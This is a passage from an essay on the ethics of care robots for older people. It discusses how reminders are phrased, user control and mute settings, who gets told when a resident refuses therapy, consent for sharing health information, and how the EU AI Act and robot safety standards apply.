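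Robbie could have said "It's time for your exercises" instead. Both sentences leave Brian free to stay in his chair, so on Dworkin's account neither interferes with him. But staying put after an instruction can feel like disobedience, while "no" is one of the two answers the robot's question allows. Someone who holds Shiffrin's view would also prefer the question, because it leaves the decision about this afternoon with Brian.

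If a robot repeats a question until the person says yes, the question can work as an instruction. A yes-or-no question also leaves no room for most of what people say to each other about exercise, such as "after lunch", "my knee hurts" or "why?" But two options may be easier for a person with dementia than an open question, and a robot that has to recognise only two words will misinterpret the answer less often.

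Brian's dementia also makes his "no" harder to interpret. He may be tired that day, or he may have forgotten that he likes the exercises once he starts. Asking again an hour later seems reasonable in either case. But if he refuses every day for two weeks, more asking won't help, and someone who knows him should find out what is wrong with the exercises.

Momotaz Begum, the professor who runs the project, asked focus groups in memory-care units what kind of robot they would like as a companion at home. Many preferred something like a pet, and people said Robbie's model looked like a coat hanger. "But what we learned over time is that the look doesn't matter," she told the reporter. This is a developer's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the idea that people care less about a robot's form once it does something they need. The head of the company that makes the robot thinks looks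 matter more and argues that a humanoid would set people's expectations too high.

### Who sets the reminders, and who can stop them

Robbie's question is polite, but someone still had to decide that it would come several times a day. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, looked at how much it matters who makes such decisions. They described four versions of an earlier model of the same robot and asked people how much control they would feel they had with each. The ratings ran from 1 to 5. These are the values that the team's statistical model gives:

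| Version of the robot | Who decides what it does | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by its user | The user, moment by moment | 3.4 |
| Acts by itself after the user has taught it | The user, in advance | 2.5 |
| Acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a hired professional | The professional | 1.4 |

When the user is in charge, letting the robot act by itself lowers the score by about 0.9 points. Putting someone else in charge lowers it by about 2 points, even if the robot does nothing by itself. Whether the robot acts by itself then makes almost no difference. If the person in charge is a professional the user trusts, the score rises to 2.6, about the same as for the robot she taught herself.

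The participants were 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, who imagined the robots from descriptions. The professional was a stranger who could log in whenever the robot was on, so some of the discomfort was probably about being watched. Many people would trust a daughter in that role. But the result suggests that owners can feel in charge of a robot that isn't simple or passive, as long as they told it what to do themselves.

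In the Misty study, someone else always entered the reminders. Participants complained that older people couldn't enter their own, which is evidence from actual use for letting them do so. Hofstede and colleagues didn't compare different numbers of reminders, so their study can't show how many are too many. The right number probably varies from person to person, as it did in the simulated home in Manchester, where Alice wanted Ziggy to be less "in your face".

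A robot could also work out for itself how many reminders to give. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, in which the user changes a setting, from personalisation, in which the robot infers what suits her. One of their examples of a setting is how often the robot speaks up. If the user chooses this herself, she knows when it changes and why. But changing settings takes effort, which puts people with little time or technical confidence at a disadvantage, like those who struggled with Misty's tablet. If the robot infers the number, she has nothing to learn, but she may not notice that it has started reminding her more often because it has inferred that her memory is getting worse.

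The robot could combine them by saying, "You usually ignore the three o'clock reminder. Shall I stop it?" She only has to answer, and nothing changes without her agreement. Andriella and colleagues discuss involving people at key points like this, and warn that doing so slows the system down and that users may stop engaging over time. For something as small as a reminder about water, those drawbacks seem acceptable.

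Of all these controls, being able to silence the robot has the best support. Older people couldn't mute an earlier version of the Misty system, which raised ethical concerns, so the developers added the sleep mode. In the later study, it made people feel more in control. But it silences everything, so a woman who is tired of lunch reminders may put up with them to keep the reminder about her heart tablets. A separate switch for each kind of reminder would solve this. A sleep mode that ends automatically might also suit the older people in Poznań who wanted TIAGo to turn itself back on.

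### Who hears about a refusal

Most of the older people who lived with Misty worried little about privacy, largely because they trusted the carers who received their answers. Some said they had nothing to hide. Their relatives and professional carers worried more, including about being filmed themselves.

Older people may object to a robot that reports on them if they can't choose what it reports. Misty passed on what participants entered on the tablet, and one Italian participant felt in control because he or she was "the one who decides when and what to report". A robot that automatically detects how often someone gets up at night doesn't offer that choice.

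In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed 23 residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a Swiss nursing home and held two focus groups about a planned robot that would find residents, remind them of a therapy session and walk with them to it. None of the participants had lived with this robot, but their opinions were about a specific job in a place they knew well.

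All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go. "It should motivate but not decide," said a relative. But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate people before accepting a refusal. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Two relatives thought the robot should show some authority, as long as it was polite. The residents were more interested in choosing which of the robot's services to use. One was reluctant to tell a robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it.

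Therapists also wanted the robot to tell them about refusals. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot explain the benefits of therapy, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff, who can step in if necessary. They see this as a way to respect autonomy without giving up on care.

That depends on what the therapist does next. If she comes to ask whether the resident is in pain, the message has helped both of them. If she comes to fetch him, his refusal has only delayed things by ten minutes, and the robot's acceptance of it was a formality. He might also have said yes if he had known that "no" would bring staff to his door. The robot should at least tell him, "That's fine. I'll let your therapist know you're not coming."

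The authors are stricter about health information. When the robot notices that a resident isn't feeling well, they want it to ask for his consent before telling carers. This fits one resident's expectation that anything told to the robot would stay confidential. It is odd to protect that information but not his refusal of therapy, because people often refuse therapy for health reasons. The robot may have to tell the therapist that the session is off, since she is waiting for him, but it can leave out the reason unless he agrees to share it.

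Staff were least willing to let residents decide about the journey back to their rooms. One carer said that some residents can't judge the danger of returning alone, and that staff then have to search for them. Zhong and Schmiedel would have the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and alert staff. The same setting wouldn't suit everybody, because this looks excessive for a resident who knows the building, and the alert may come too late for one who often gets lost.

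### Choosing the form and voice, and sending the robot back

Misty's users could adjust its voice, but the researchers chose its body. The Dutch comparison is a modest reason to let users choose the body too, because people who had lived with both versions disagreed about which was better. Users would learn more from a trial week with each version than from a catalogue.

The voice may deserve as much attention as the face. In a survey that Sirizi and colleagues describe, people rated the acceptability of a robot's appearance at about 4.6 out of 7 and its voice at 3.6. Changing a voice is also far cheaper than changing a body. But letting residents pick a robot's colour and accent doesn't by itself give them much control, because it doesn't affect who receives the robot's reports.

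Being able to send the robot back matters more, since it is the one control that works when all the others fail. The Korean Americans who gave back their Hyodol used it. But returning a robot means losing everything it does. If María liked the company and hated the alerts to her son, she would have to give up the company to stop the alerts. Returning a robot also gets harder with time. Some of Misty's users were unhappy when the researchers took it away after a few weeks, and Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro.

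When the robot leaves, the information it has learned about the person also goes with it. Andriella and colleagues want makers to plan for deleting or archiving this information and for people who withdraw their consent. They point out that if someone reuses one person's profile for another, its mistakes can carry over. They also recommend that robots forget some things while still in use, so that they don't keep responding to needs a person no longer has. For example, a woman who needed a lot of prompting after a hip operation shouldn't still get it once she has recovered.

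### What the law covers

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban covers a system only if it materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maker doesn't have to intend this.

A talking doll that kept a lonely man subscribed by pleading with him not to cancel, until he could no longer pay for heating, might well meet that test, but most of the conduct in the debate about paternalism wouldn't. A robot that nags a woman into walking every day has distorted her behaviour, but she is probably healthier for it. The ban is about harm, whereas paternalists try to do people good and sometimes succeed. It therefore does little for someone who objects that nobody asked her.

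The Act also requires risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues note that robots for health care at home won't always count as medical devices. Even when these requirements apply, the oversight may come from a nurse or the manufacturer. That can prevent accidents without giving the older person any more say.

EU data protection law limits what companies and care providers may do with personal information, while machinery rules and safety standards deal mainly with physical injury. A revised international standard for service robots, ISO 13482, identifies constant use of a robot as a possible cause of mental stress, but according to Karaosmanoglu and colleagues, it offers little guidance on emotional attachment, dependency or changes in the user's autonomy.

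The AI Act's duties for those who use AI systems mostly don't cover relatives, because people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. The duties apply to a care home that deploys a robot, but not to a son who sets one up for his mother. He can schedule twelve reminders a day without breaking any rule about AI, and he doesn't have to ask her first unless the maker has built the robot to require her approval for new reminders.

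A care home has more duties, but formally meeting them can also hide poor practice. A home may have a signed consent form for every resident and still send every refusal to the nurses' station because that was the robot's default setting. Someone there has to decide which refusals staff need to know about, and tell the residents. It would help if the robot weren't also meant to reduce that person's workload. In the Misty study, some professional carers were glad that they no longer had to phone their clients every day, while many of the people involved, old and young, said they valued direct contact. A home could have the robot give lunch reminders while carers continue to make the phone calls.
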